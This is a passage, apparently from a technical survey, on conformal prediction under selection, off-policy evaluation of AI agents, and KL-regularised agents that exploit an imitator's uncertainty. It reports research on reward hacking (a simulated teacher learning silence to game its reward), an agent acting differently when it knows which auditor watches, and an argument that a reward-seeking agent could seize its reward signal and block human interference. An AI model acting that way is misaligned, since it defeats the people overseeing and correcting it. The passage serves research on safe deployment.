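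Estimated harm rates have the same problem. Suppose 100 candidate policies each cause harm 2% of the time, and the user will accept at most 1%. If each estimate is as informative as 1,000 ordinary cases, each policy has about a 1% chance of appearing to meet the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one policy appears to meet it is nearly two in three. The user would then deploy a policy that causes twice the permitted harm. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that the earlier methods can describe what a fixed policy will do, but that using their output to select a policy makes the selected policy depend on the data, which their guarantees don't account for.

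The theorem on feedback covariate shift allows any rule that ignores the order of the data. In principle, the engineer could therefore treat the choice of λ as part of the design algorithm and rerun it for every weight. The prediction sets would widen where necessary and keep their coverage. This doesn't work for a harm rate, because there is no set to widen. The policy itself has to become more cautious until its harm rate is acceptable, and the theorem gives no guarantee for choosing the level of caution this way.

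## 2024–2026: correcting for a known selection rule

A forecast, unlike a harm rate, can have a prediction set that the user can widen. If someone picks a case because its forecast looks promising, a wider set can restore the promised coverage, provided the user knows the selection rule.

### How much coverage selection can cost

Suppose the true activity of chemical compounds follows a standard normal distribution, and a model's prediction equals the true activity plus an independent standard normal error. With plenty of calibration data, split conformal prediction gives every compound an interval of the prediction ± 1.96, which contains the true activity 95% of the time. But if a chemist tests only the 1% of compounds with the highest predictions, the interval misses the true activity for about 46% of them. Selecting high predictions favors compounds with positive errors (the optimizer's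 curse), and the average error in this top 1% is +1.9.

Selecting cases that look certain has a similar effect. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) considers a classifier with two possible labels that reports only prediction sets containing a single label. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the reported sets. If 5% of all sets are wrong and the classifier reports 20% of all sets, a quarter of the reported sets are wrong. An agent that acts only when its prediction set contains a single label selects cases in this way.

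Selection can also raise coverage. Jin and Ren ranked compounds from an HIV screening dataset by predicted activity. With one common score, split conformal sets had too little coverage for the lowest-ranked compounds and more than necessary for the highest-ranked ones. Another score reversed the pattern. A fixed safety margin would therefore be too small for some selections and larger than necessary for others.

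### Swapping the selected case with calibration cases

In 2024 Jin and Ren introduced a correction that works for a wide range of selection rules. There are n calibration cases with known outcomes and m new cases, and a rule has picked new case j. The method then works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate outcome y for case j.
2. For each calibration case i, let the two cases change places. The input of case i takes position j among the new cases, and case j joins the calibration data with outcome y.
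3. Rerun the selection rule on the swapped data, and keep case i if the rule still picks position j.
4. Calculate the split conformal threshold from the k cases kept, and include y in the prediction set if its score for case j is at most that threshold.

The theorem requires that the selection rule not depend on the order of the calibration data, and that the calibration cases and case j be exchangeable given the inputs of the other new cases. Coverage given that the rule picks case j is then at least 1 − α, for any model and any number of cases. If no scores are tied, this coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1/(k+1).

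If we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one before the selection. Learning that the rule picked position j excludes every case that it would not have picked in that position, but the remaining cases stay equally likely. When y is the true outcome, the remaining cases are exactly case j and the calibration cases that the method keeps, so the usual rank argument applies to them.

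In the chemist's example, the method sets the interval using the calibration compounds with similarly high predictions. The interval widens from ±1.96 to about ±3.1, and coverage among the selected compounds returns to 95%.

Some methods instead control the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the outcome, counted as zero when the rule selects nothing. Jin and Ren point out that with one new case, this rate is the probability that the rule selects the case and the set misses. Any marginal guarantee keeps that probability below α. An agent that acts in 5% of situations and is wrong every time it acts would have a false coverage rate of only 5%.

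### Rules that are cheap to rerun

If the selection rule uses only inputs, the method keeps the same calibration cases for every candidate outcome, so each selected case requires at most n reruns. A rule that picks the K new cases with the highest predictions requires no reruns. The method then keeps a calibration case if its prediction is above the (K+1)-th highest among the new cases, because it would have made the top K if it had replaced any one of the selected cases.

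The method can also handle more complicated rules. A rule that maximizes total predicted benefit within a budget needs a new optimization for every swap. If a rule uses past outcomes only to check whether each one exceeds a threshold, the method needs just two collections of calibration cases, one for candidate outcomes above the threshold and one for those below. For rules that pick cases with narrow preliminary prediction sets, Jin and Ren derive a slightly larger set that is quick to compute.

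They tested this last kind of rule on hospital data, with 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 new ones. The rule selected patients whose preliminary interval for length of stay in intensive care was at most five days wide. Over 500 random splits of the data, the preliminary intervals covered too few of the selected patients' outcomes, while the corrected ones had almost exactly the target coverage. The correction worked equally well in 1,000 runs where an approximate optimizer chose drug candidates under a budget and ordinary intervals missed far too often. Each experiment split a single dataset at random, so exchangeability held by construction. The results show that the method handles complicated rules, but the experiments don't test what happens when new cases differ from old ones.

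### What it means to know the rule

A selection rule is known if the user can rerun it on hypothetical data, as with a program that ranks compounds. The rule is not known if a chemist reads through a list and picks whatever looks interesting, because nobody can find out what that chemist would have picked from a slightly different list. If the rule uses random numbers, the user has to record them and reuse them in every rerun.

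The rule must also include every step of the selection. Suppose an agent's planner picks an action, the method computes a corrected prediction set, and the agent acts only if this set excludes "harm". This check is a second selection that the guarantee doesn't cover. If the agent takes 10% of the picked actions, up to half of those could cause harm at α = 0.05. The user could make the check part of the rule and compute a new set, but the new set may include "harm".

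### Selection with deliberate noise

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different choice, and its method needs no reruns. Several models each provide a prediction set for the same case, and the user wants the smallest. Always taking the smallest can ruin coverage, since a set may be small because it is wrong.

Their solution is to choose at random, in a way that depends only weakly on the data. A selection method is (η, τ)-stable if there is a fixed distribution over the models such that, whatever the data, the probability of choosing from any group of models is at most e^η times its fixed probability, plus τ. If each set misses the outcome with probability at most α, the chosen set misses it with probability at most αe^η + τ. To bring this back to α, the user calibrates each set at the stricter level

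(α − τ)e^(−η).

For α = 0.05, η = ln 2 and τ = 0, this is 0.05/2 = 0.025, which requires at least 39 calibration cases instead of 19. Raising τ to 0.01 lowers it to 0.02, which requires at least 49 cases.

With τ = 0, this is the bounded-ratio inequality again. Suppose ten models are equally likely under the fixed distribution and η = ln 2. The optimal stable method then picks at random among the five smallest sets, as a 0.5-quantilizer would. Always picking the smallest set requires e^η = 10, so each set must have a miscoverage rate of at most 0.5%.

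The bound can't be improved in general. Hegazy and colleagues give an example in which one of K models, chosen at random for each case, returns an empty set while the others return every outcome. Each model is wrong with probability 1/K, but the stable method that favours small sets is wrong with probability e^η/K.

The same theorem covers a noisy choice among different cases if we treat the list of all their outcomes as the unknown quantity. The guarantee then holds on average over whichever case the method picks, but not separately for each case given that it was picked.

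### Selection over a stream of cases

An agent usually receives cases one at a time, and its earlier choices affect later ones. For instance, a laboratory with a limited budget may become more selective after each compound it tests. This selection rule depends on the order of past cases, which violates a condition of the swap theorem.

In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, Sale and Ramdas (2025) found an error in CAP, a method Bao and others proposed for this setting in 2024. CAP keeps a past case if today's rule would select it and the rule used at the time would have made the same decision about today's case. Swapping that past case with today's then leaves the history of decisions unchanged. But swapping two of the past cases that CAP keeps may still change the history, so the cases are not exchangeable and the claimed guarantee fails.

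Their own method, EXPRESS, keeps a past case only if every earlier rule would have treated it the same way as today's case. This restores the guarantee but leaves few cases to calibrate on. In a simulation with 30 past cases and a permitted error rate of 40%, EXPRESS had exact coverage, but about 17.7% of its intervals were infinite. Under the usual rank formula, a finite interval requires only two comparable cases at that error rate but 19 at 5%, so infinite intervals would be far more common at 5%. Variants that look back only a few steps, or combine EXPRESS with calibration data from before the stream began, reduce the problem.

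Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, replaced swaps with random reorderings of the entire history:

1. Add today's case, with a candidate outcome y, to the past cases.
2. Draw M random orders of all these cases and rerun the selection rule on each.
3. Keep the orders in which the rule selects whichever case comes last, along with the true order.
4. Include y if, in more than a share α of the kept orders, the last case has a score at least as high as today's case.

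If the data are exchangeable, the true order is no more likely than any of the random ones. Coverage given selection is therefore at least 1 − α for any rule and any M. A small M only makes the sets less informative. At α = 0.05, at least 19 random orders must remain after step 3 before the method can exclude anything. If the rule selects 1% of cases, this takes about 1,900 random orders. With a history of 200 cases, the user may then have to replay 380,000 decisions.

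Zheng and Jin tested the reordering method on a dataset of 30,060 drug-target pairs, using a selection rule that became stricter with each selection. They ran 10,000 trials of 200 steps with a 60% coverage target. Split conformal prediction's coverage stayed well below the target. EXPRESS's coverage was above it, but its median interval was infinite after step 180. The reordering method's coverage stayed at or slightly above the target, and its intervals were always finite once it had about 40 labelled cases.

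OnlineSCI, the method from *Online selective conformal inference*, instead adjusts its threshold once the outcomes of the selected cases are known. In the same experiment, its coverage depended heavily on its settings. One setting worked well, another gave too little coverage early on, and a third was too conservative throughout.

Adaptive conformal inference, an older method of this kind, has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not. Under the bound that Sale and Ramdas give, the error rate among selected cases is within 9.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 selections and within about 1 point after 10,000, with α = 0.05 and a step size of 0.01. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so an agent that is right about thousands of routine cases could still be wrong about the most important one. The method also requires someone to observe the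 outcome of every selected case.

### When nobody knows why outcomes went unrecorded

Selection can also affect the calibration data. A log of an agent's mistakes may contain only the ones that somebody noticed, and people may notice large losses more often than small ones. If the chance of recording an outcome depends on the outcome in an unknown way, the recorded cases may provide very little information about the rest.

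*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) shows when an additional variable, called an instrument, can help. An instrument is always recorded and, among cases with the same input, is independent of the outcome. To be useful, it should also affect the chance that the outcome is recorded. In a survey in Zambia, for example, some interviewers may have been better at persuading people to take an HIV test, but a person's HIV status is unlikely to depend on which interviewer visited.

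How much an instrument helps depends on what Lee and colleagues call the identification index:

Γ = E[ max over z of P(recorded | X, Y, Z = z) ].

Γ is the average probability, over all cases, that the outcome is recorded when each input X and outcome Y is paired with the instrument value z that makes recording most likely. Suppose 10% of an agent's losses are large. Auditor A records 99% of large losses and 50% of small ones, while auditor B records 40% of large losses and 98% of small ones. Alone, A would record 54.9% of losses and B 92.2%. Using the higher rate for each size of loss gives Γ = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.981.

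If Γ is below 1 − α, every method that is valid whenever the instrument condition holds has prediction sets of infinite average length, even if it is given the exact distribution of the recorded data. The proof resembles the one from 2012. A share 1 − Γ of outcomes is unobserved under every instrument value and could lie anywhere. Because this share is larger than α, a valid method can't miss all of it.

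If Γ is above 1 − α, finite sets are possible. The method counts every invisible outcome as a miss and sets its threshold accordingly. With the two auditors and α = 0.05, the invisible outcomes account for 1.9 percentage points of the permitted error rate, leaving 3.1 for the visible ones. Neither auditor alone would be enough for a 95% guarantee.

In practice, the user has to estimate the recording probabilities, so coverage is only approximate. Lee and colleagues hid some of the known outcomes in British wage data and American height data, in a way that depended on the outcomes' values. With a 90% target, their method, which uses an instrument, had 90.3% coverage for wages and 87.0% for heights in one setting. Weighted conformal prediction, which assumes that recording depends only on the inputs, had 86.8% and 84.7%.

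An estimated index clearly above 1 would show that the instrument condition is false, but data cannot confirm the condition, even if the index is below 1. Assigning auditors to cases at random removes one source of doubt, but the condition still fails if an agent can tell which auditor is watching and behaves differently as a result.

### Replaying an agent's planner

An agent's planner is also a selection rule, because it considers m candidate actions and picks the one with the highest predicted value. If the planner scores a fixed list with a fixed model, replaying the selection is easy. A calibration case counts as comparable if its predicted value is higher than the runner-up's.

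The data requirements are harder to meet. If the m candidates come from the same distribution as the n calibration cases, the expected number of comparable cases is 2n/(m + 1). With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 calibration cases, that is about two, so the prediction set is usually infinite and contains every possible outcome. With about 9,500 calibration cases, the average rises to 19, but the number varies so widely that the set is finite only 42% of the time. A finite set 90% of the time requires about 36,000 calibration cases, each with an observed outcome. The union bound for best-of-N sampling always gives a finite set with about 20,000 cases, but its threshold is the highest score in the calibration data. The swap method uses a quantile of the comparable cases' scores, which can give much narrower sets.

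Computing time becomes the main difficulty when the planner runs a long search. If one run takes a minute and there are 10,000 calibration cases, replaying a single decision takes about a week. If the planner also learns from the calibration outcomes, the user must repeat the replay for each candidate outcome.

Even a perfect replay of the selection rule doesn't make the guarantee hold if the candidates come from a different distribution than the calibration data. Suppose 100 of the human-written commands in the calibration data would have beaten the runner-up, and two of them caused harm. At α = 0.05, the prediction set for the planner's command will then typically exclude "harm". But if the planner has written a kind of command that people never use, and half of such commands cause harm, that set will be wrong half the time. The swaps only show which old commands the planner would have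 chosen, so they can't reveal whether the new command behaves like them.

The theorem can fail to apply even when every candidate is of a familiar kind, because it requires exchangeability given the other candidates. A planner's candidates usually all concern the same situation. If 999 candidates are treatments for one patient, the remaining one is almost certainly for that patient too, while the calibration cases concern other people.

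A user can avoid this problem by treating each past decision as one case, made up of the situation, the list of candidates and the outcome of the chosen action. Every such case has already been through the planner, so split conformal prediction covers the next decision without any swapping, and 19 past decisions are enough for a finite set at α = 0.05. The planner and the distribution of situations must stay the same, so the guarantee no longer holds once the agent is retrained or moves on to a new kind of task.

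## What an agent's own randomization can and cannot justify

If an agent draws its actions at random, anyone with access to the versions before and after retraining can calculate how much retraining changed the way it acts. *Conformal Policy Control*, which chooses a policy using the policy's own action probabilities, therefore treats the density ratio as known. The paper adds an important condition in a footnote, that the environment is stationary.

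### Contexts, actions and outcomes

A case consists of a context x, an action a and an outcome y. Its probability is the product of three parts: how often the context arises, how often the policy takes the action there, and how often the outcome follows. The density ratio between new and old cases therefore has three factors as well:

(p(x)/p₀(x)) · (π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) · (P(y | x, a)/P₀(y | x, a)).

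The subscript 0 marks the old distributions. Recorded action probabilities give the middle factor but no information about the other two, which importance weighting sets to 1.

That can be a serious mistake. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes files, 2% of deletions destroyed something important, and an estimated 0.4% of actions would cause accidents under a new agent that deletes ten times as often. Suppose 98% of the old tasks were on test servers, where 1% of deletions did damage, and 2% were on live servers, where 51% did. If users then assign the new agent to live servers for half of its tasks, 26% of its deletions do damage and its accident rate is 5.2%. This is 13 times the estimate, even though every action probability in the calculation was correct.

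Outcomes can change even if the tasks stay the same, for instance when a company stops making nightly backups. Only new outcomes can reveal such a change, and some of them may be the accidents that the guarantee was meant to limit. Guo and colleagues assume that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, so the first factor cancels. *Conformal Policy Control* acknowledges that a shift in contexts may require recalibration.

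Comparisons based on the log can also mislead if users choose which model to use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that the same traits may affect both which language model a person chooses and how they judge its answers. If experts prefer model B and grade strictly, B's ratings will be lower than they would be among all users. Token probabilities cannot correct for this, because nobody randomized the choice of model. Assigning even a small share of users to models at random would provide a fair comparison.

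### Actions that the base policy never takes

To keep a new policy's harm rate within a stated tolerance, *Conformal Policy Control* limits the density ratio between that policy and a trusted base policy by clipping. For a cap β, the restricted policy takes each action with probability proportional to

min(π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x)).

If the base policy takes an action 0.1% of the time and the new policy takes it 50% of the time, the action gets a weight of 1% when β = 10. If the base policy never takes an action, that action gets a weight of zero, however large β is.

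The theory requires all the policies to give positive probability to the same actions. To ensure this, the paper suggests mixing a little of the base policy into the new one, giving (1 − δ)π + δπ₀. The mixture can take every action that the base policy takes, but it may also take actions that the base policy never does. Suppose the new policy takes such an action half of the time and δ = 1%. The mixture then takes it 49.5% of the time, and clipping removes it completely. The guarantee still holds, but it only covers behaviour that reweights the base policy's existing actions.

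A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string a positive probability, so overlap formally holds. This helps little if the probability is tiny. Suppose the base policy issues a command with probability 10⁻¹². If the new policy's probability is capped at 1,000 times the base policy's, the new policy can issue the command with probability up to about 10⁻⁹, but even a log of a billion base-policy actions would almost certainly contain no example of it.

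### Overlap when contexts are detailed

Useful estimates need a stronger condition, strict overlap. With two possible actions, it requires each to have a probability of at least η in every context. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this restricts the data. Suppose both actions are equally common overall and η = 10%. Then no context can be more than nine times as likely among cases with one action as among cases with the other. If contexts have p independent features, the two groups' averages can differ by at most 2.7/√p standard deviations on a typical feature. That is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. With normally distributed features, strict overlap rules out any difference between the groups, because the ratio of a context's likelihoods in the two groups would otherwise grow without limit in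 the tails.

This is a strong assumption for doctors' records, because detailed records usually make it easy to predict which treatment a patient got. An engineer can make it true for an agent by giving each action a minimum probability. The drawback, which the result of D'Amour and colleagues describes, is that with η = 10% the agent must take each action at least 10% of the time, even where the context makes clear that the action is wrong.

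Strict overlap is easier to maintain if the agent's choice depends only on a short summary of the context, because overlap in the summary is then enough. For example, if an agent chooses between two tools based only on the type of request, and gives each tool at least a 10% chance for every type, strict overlap holds however long the requests are.

### Exploring to widen the base policy

An engineer can deal with missing overlap in advance by making the base policy try new actions occasionally. If harm is bounded and repairable, the engineer can do this without knowing anything about those actions. For example, if the permitted harm rate is 1% and the existing policy's rate is 0.5%, the agent can try new actions in about 0.5% of its decisions and stay within the limit even if all of them cause harm. *Conformal Policy Control* accepts any base policy whose risk is within the tolerance, so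 the modified policy still qualifies.

But exploring this way is slow. Showing with 95% confidence that one kind of action causes harm less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without harm, which means 60,000 decisions at a 0.5% exploration rate. For 100 kinds of action, it takes six million. If the possible harm is 1,000 times as bad, the exploration rate has to be 1,000 times lower, and a single kind takes 60 million decisions. *Conformal Policy Control* also notes that an agent that violates safety constraints may have to go offline, which stops it from collecting more data.

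Exploration is also limited to actions that the exploring policy can generate. If an engineer recalibrates after each round and lets a rare action become ten times more likely each time, an action with a probability of one in a million could become routine after six rounds, but an action with a probability of zero would stay at zero. A more capable agent may invent actions that no earlier policy could have produced, so logs from earlier policies won't contain them.

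### Ratios over long tasks

Per-step ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.05 becomes about 17,000 over 200 steps. For the bounded-ratio inequality to guarantee a failure rate below 0.1%, the base policy would have to fail in fewer than one in 17 million tasks.

Estimates from a log may be much better than this worst case suggests. Suppose the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new agent takes the first one 52.5% of the time. The ratios at each step are then 1.05 and 0.95. After 200 steps, a log of 1,000 tasks still has an effective sample size of about 600. But if the new agent takes the first action 75% of the time, the effective sample size falls to about 12 after 20 steps and about 1 after 31.

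Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, gave this problem its usual name and proposed a remedy. Their method weights single steps instead of whole sequences. A step with action a in state s gets the weight

(d(s)/d₀(s)) · (π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)),

where d(s) and d₀(s) are the shares of time that the new and old policies spend in state s.

Their example is an agent that moves around a circle. Suppose the old policy steps clockwise 75% of the time and the new one steps counterclockwise 75% of the time. If we weight whole sequences of 20 steps, 23 million sequences logged under the old policy give about as much information as one sequence from the new policy. But each policy spends the same amount of time at every position, so the state ratio is 1, and each step gets a weight of 3 or 1/3 however long the task is.

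The state ratio is usually unknown because it depends on how the environment responds. Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate it from the balance condition that the new policy must be in a state as often as it arrives there from other states. This requires several assumptions that a log of action probabilities cannot support. The log must contain the complete state, and the next state may depend only on the current state and action. The old policy must visit every state. For long-run averages, the new policy must also settle into a unique distribution over states, which can fail if the agent can end up in either of two states that it can never leave. Uniqueness is a mild requirement if later steps count for less. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) uses similar conditions. Like other estimated ratios, the state ratio is least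 reliable where old data are scarce.

Agents that work with text rarely see the complete state. An engineer can treat the whole history as the state, but this brings back the exponential ratio, as Zhang and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*. They found conditions on the old data that avoid it for policies that use only the latest observation. Language models normally use their whole history. For such policies, Zhang and Jiang (2025) proved in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* that methods that query the new policy only on histories in the log cannot in general avoid a data requirement that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions per step, there are about a billion possible action histories after 30 steps, so a log of a million tasks leaves out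 at least 99.9% of them.

Methods that fit a model of the environment can avoid this problem under further conditions, including that the true environment is one of the candidate models. But that condition is an assumption about how the environment responds to actions, and single decisions don't require such an assumption when the action probabilities are recorded.

### Errors in recorded token probabilities

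The middle factor has been exact so far, but keeping it exact for language models takes some care. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so every text has probability 1 or 0, whatever the token probabilities were, and there is no overlap wherever the old and new policies disagree.

Top-p sampling is a milder version. It draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%, for example, and scales their probabilities up to sum to 100%. A token to which the model gave 60% then has a probability of 67%. If the log contains the original probabilities and every one of 100 tokens needs the same correction, the logged probability of the whole text is too low by a factor of about 38,000. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch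 in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the distribution that the sampler actually used and storing the tokens themselves, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence. The choice of which responses to keep must not depend on their outcomes.

Rounding is another source of error. Developers usually generate text with one program and train the model with another, and the two do the same arithmetic in different ways. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that identical weights usually gave nearly identical probabilities, but some tokens differed by a factor of almost 2.7. For example, the first program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the second gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line. Even the number of requests processed together can change the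 result. Engineers can eliminate this error, because the researchers built a generator that matches the training program exactly, though it runs more slowly.

Importance weighting requires the probabilities from the time of decoding, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes. Recalculated probabilities can be very inaccurate. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on a clone of the policy that had produced their log. Every ratio should have been 1, but with recalculated probabilities the effective sample size was 26% of the actual sample size.

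*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting each token separately accounts only for the choice of the next token, not the frequency of the text before it. Single-token ratios stay small, but a full correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens, so the curse of horizon can begin within a single answer. For the total ratio of a 1,000-token answer to stay at or below 10, the average KL divergence per token can be at most 0.0023.

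Model updates can quickly make importance weighting unreliable. Li and colleagues kept training a small model on answers from its original version. After 11 training steps, the effective sample size of the probability ratio between the two versions had fallen below half the actual sample size, and importance-weighted training began to diverge from training on fresh answers. A log therefore has to record which version of the model took each action.

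### From text to actions

The action an agent takes can also differ from the text it writes. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated household that wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there. The simulator had no such command, so other software substituted the first of the closest matches and sent the agent to a cabinet. The exact probability of going to the cabinet is the total probability of all the texts that the software would have converted into that command, and nobody can list them all.

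An engineer can avoid this sum by treating the text as the action and the conversion software as part of the environment. The weights are then valid if the log contains the original text and its probabilities, but they are noisier. Suppose a command has two equivalent spellings. The old agent uses each half of the time, and the new agent always uses the first. The two agents behave identically, but the ratios are 2 and 0, which halves the effective sample size. After 20 such commands, a million logged sequences have an effective sample size of about one.

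The opposite approach is to define actions more coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each choice of tool and conversational style as the action. The researchers had to estimate the old policy's probabilities with classifiers and data from a 23-session pilot. These estimates had an average calibration error of 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. The researchers evaluated one turn at a time and did not claim unbiased estimates for long conversations.

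Sometimes no probabilities are available because the model's provider does not release them. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead gives old responses more weight if they are close in meaning to the new model's responses, as measured by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text). This assumes a kind of smoothness, namely that an automatic judge errs by similar amounts on texts with similar embeddings. However, Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that two observations that differ only in the word "not" can have similar embeddings but lead to completely different results.

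If several agents work together, the ratios multiply across agents as well as steps, so ten agents taking 20 steps each can reach the same ratio of 17,000 as one agent taking 200. The log has to cover all of these agents, because one agent's messages are part of another's context. Someone else's agent counts as part of the environment, and if it adapts to the new policy, the distribution of outcomes changes.

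### Tests on language models

Off-policy evaluation, which uses an old policy's data to predict how a new policy will perform, has worked poorly on long texts and tasks. Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested it on agents that answer questions, shop online, do simulated housework and carry out science tasks. The importance-sampling ratios for whole tasks spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and the method tended to rank policies in the wrong order, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 with their true performance. A method that combines weights with a model of outcomes produced one estimate of magnitude 6 × 10²⁰ on a task where scores lie between 0 and 1. The researchers' own method, which simulates the environment with a learned model, had an average correlation of 0.82. But most comparisons involved only five variants of one policy, and the estimated scores can be inaccurate even when the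 ranking is correct.

Landesberg and Narayan compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from less than 1% to more than 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about as good as guessing. The old policy had rarely produced the kinds of answers that the new ones typically gave, and stabilizing the weights cannot add those answers to the log. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly. This is practical for text that someone can evaluate before using it, but the outcome that matters for a command may appear only after the agent has run it.

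### Decisions that meet the conditions

Landesberg and Narayan expect weighting to remain useful for short outputs, near copies of the old policy and choices between tools. For example, a support system might pick one of five tools for each request. A random number generator outside the language model can make the choice, with a minimum probability of 2% for each tool. The log then contains exact probabilities, no ratio of new to old probability exceeds 50, and 100,000 requests include roughly 2,000 or more uses of each tool. Any text the model writes afterwards counts as part of the outcome, so its token probabilities don't matter. If the requests are unrelated and their mix is stable, the estimated harm rate of a new selection policy is unbiased. Replacing the language model would change the outcomes and require new data.

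Even here, the log provides little information about very rare disasters. If none of the 100,000 requests led to one, the bounded-ratio inequality implies only that the new policy's disaster rate is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

A coding agent that runs 200 commands on a live system is a much harder case because its early commands determine its later contexts, the ratios multiply across commands, and the most dangerous commands may be ones that no earlier agent has issued. An engineer could still randomize one decision per task, such as whether to ask a person for approval before starting. The engineer could then use the log to get a valid estimate of how changing that decision affects harm, as long as the rest of the agent and its tasks stay the same.

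## 2024–2026: the assumptions tested on agents that enter new situations

A log can't cover commands that no earlier agent has issued. A learned model of human behaviour gives a probability to every action in every situation, but in situations that no person has faced, those probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty as well as what people would do. Developers of language models have often used such a model as a base policy, penalizing an agent for its KL divergence from a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that an agent can exploit the base policy's uncertainty even if the people it models would never misbehave.

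### Close to the imitation, far from the person

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy that is close to a model imitating a person need not be close to the person. Suppose a trusted operator never deletes backups, but a model trained on the operator's records deletes them 1% of the time because the records don't rule it out. KL(operator ‖ model), which training reduces, is only 0.01. An agent that deletes backups 5% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.04 from the model but an infinite divergence from the operator.

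The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that does Bayesian prediction over all computer programs. It gives a program that is n bits long a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, then updates the weights as it observes a trusted demonstrator. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ for the imitator and U for the agent's utility function. Let v be any value below the highest expected utility that a policy could reach. If an event E occurs that has never occurred before, some policy π has expected utility above v and

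KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(history)) + d bits.

The divergence covers the rest of the agent's life. The third term describes a number that π needs for its calculations, and d is a constant for the code of a search procedure. The proof runs roughly as follows, with Δ standing for the right-hand side:

1. Take any program ν that the imitator considers. Write a program ν′ that makes the same predictions until E occurs and afterwards predicts the actions of a policy that searches for utility above v.
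2. The additions take at most Δ bits, so ν′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of ν.
3. E has never occurred, so ν and ν′ have made identical predictions and the data have not changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When E occurs, programs like ν′ therefore hold a share of at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives the utility-seeking policy about that much probability, and switching to it costs the agent at most Δ bits.

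As in the impossibility proof of 2012, two hypotheses agree on all the data and differ only where there are none.

Suppose the additions take 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of code. The divergence from the switch is then up to 1,386 nats (a nat, the unit of the earlier KL figures, is 1.44 bits). That would be huge for a single answer, but over a million actions it averages only 0.0014 nats per action. The switch can therefore stay within a limit on the average divergence per action.

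More training data barely helps. As the data grows, simple events stop being unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite very large datasets.

The theorem is worrying only if achieving near-maximal utility is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often is, because an agent rewarded through a signal could get the most reward by taking control of the signal and keeping people from interfering. An agent whose utility function captured everything people care about would not pose this problem. No one can run the idealized imitator, so whether the result applies to neural networks has to be tested empirically.

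### A simulated teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent's design limited its total KL divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats.

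With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Ten nats weren't enough for all of this, but the agent still used most of them to move towards silence.

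GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller divergence:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

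A policy that always follows a pattern can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if the base model produces that pattern at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would keep answering a student with silence that often. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the base model that imitates it. They did not measure this, because nobody knows the true distribution of the training text.

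The experiment also doesn't test the most alarming part of the theorem, because no unprecedented event triggered the change and silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to its reward. The researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little, which leaves three runs per budget. The results do support the claim that an optimizer can use a modest budget to push a predictive model into a simple pattern, then keep it there using little more of it.

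### An imitator that asks for help

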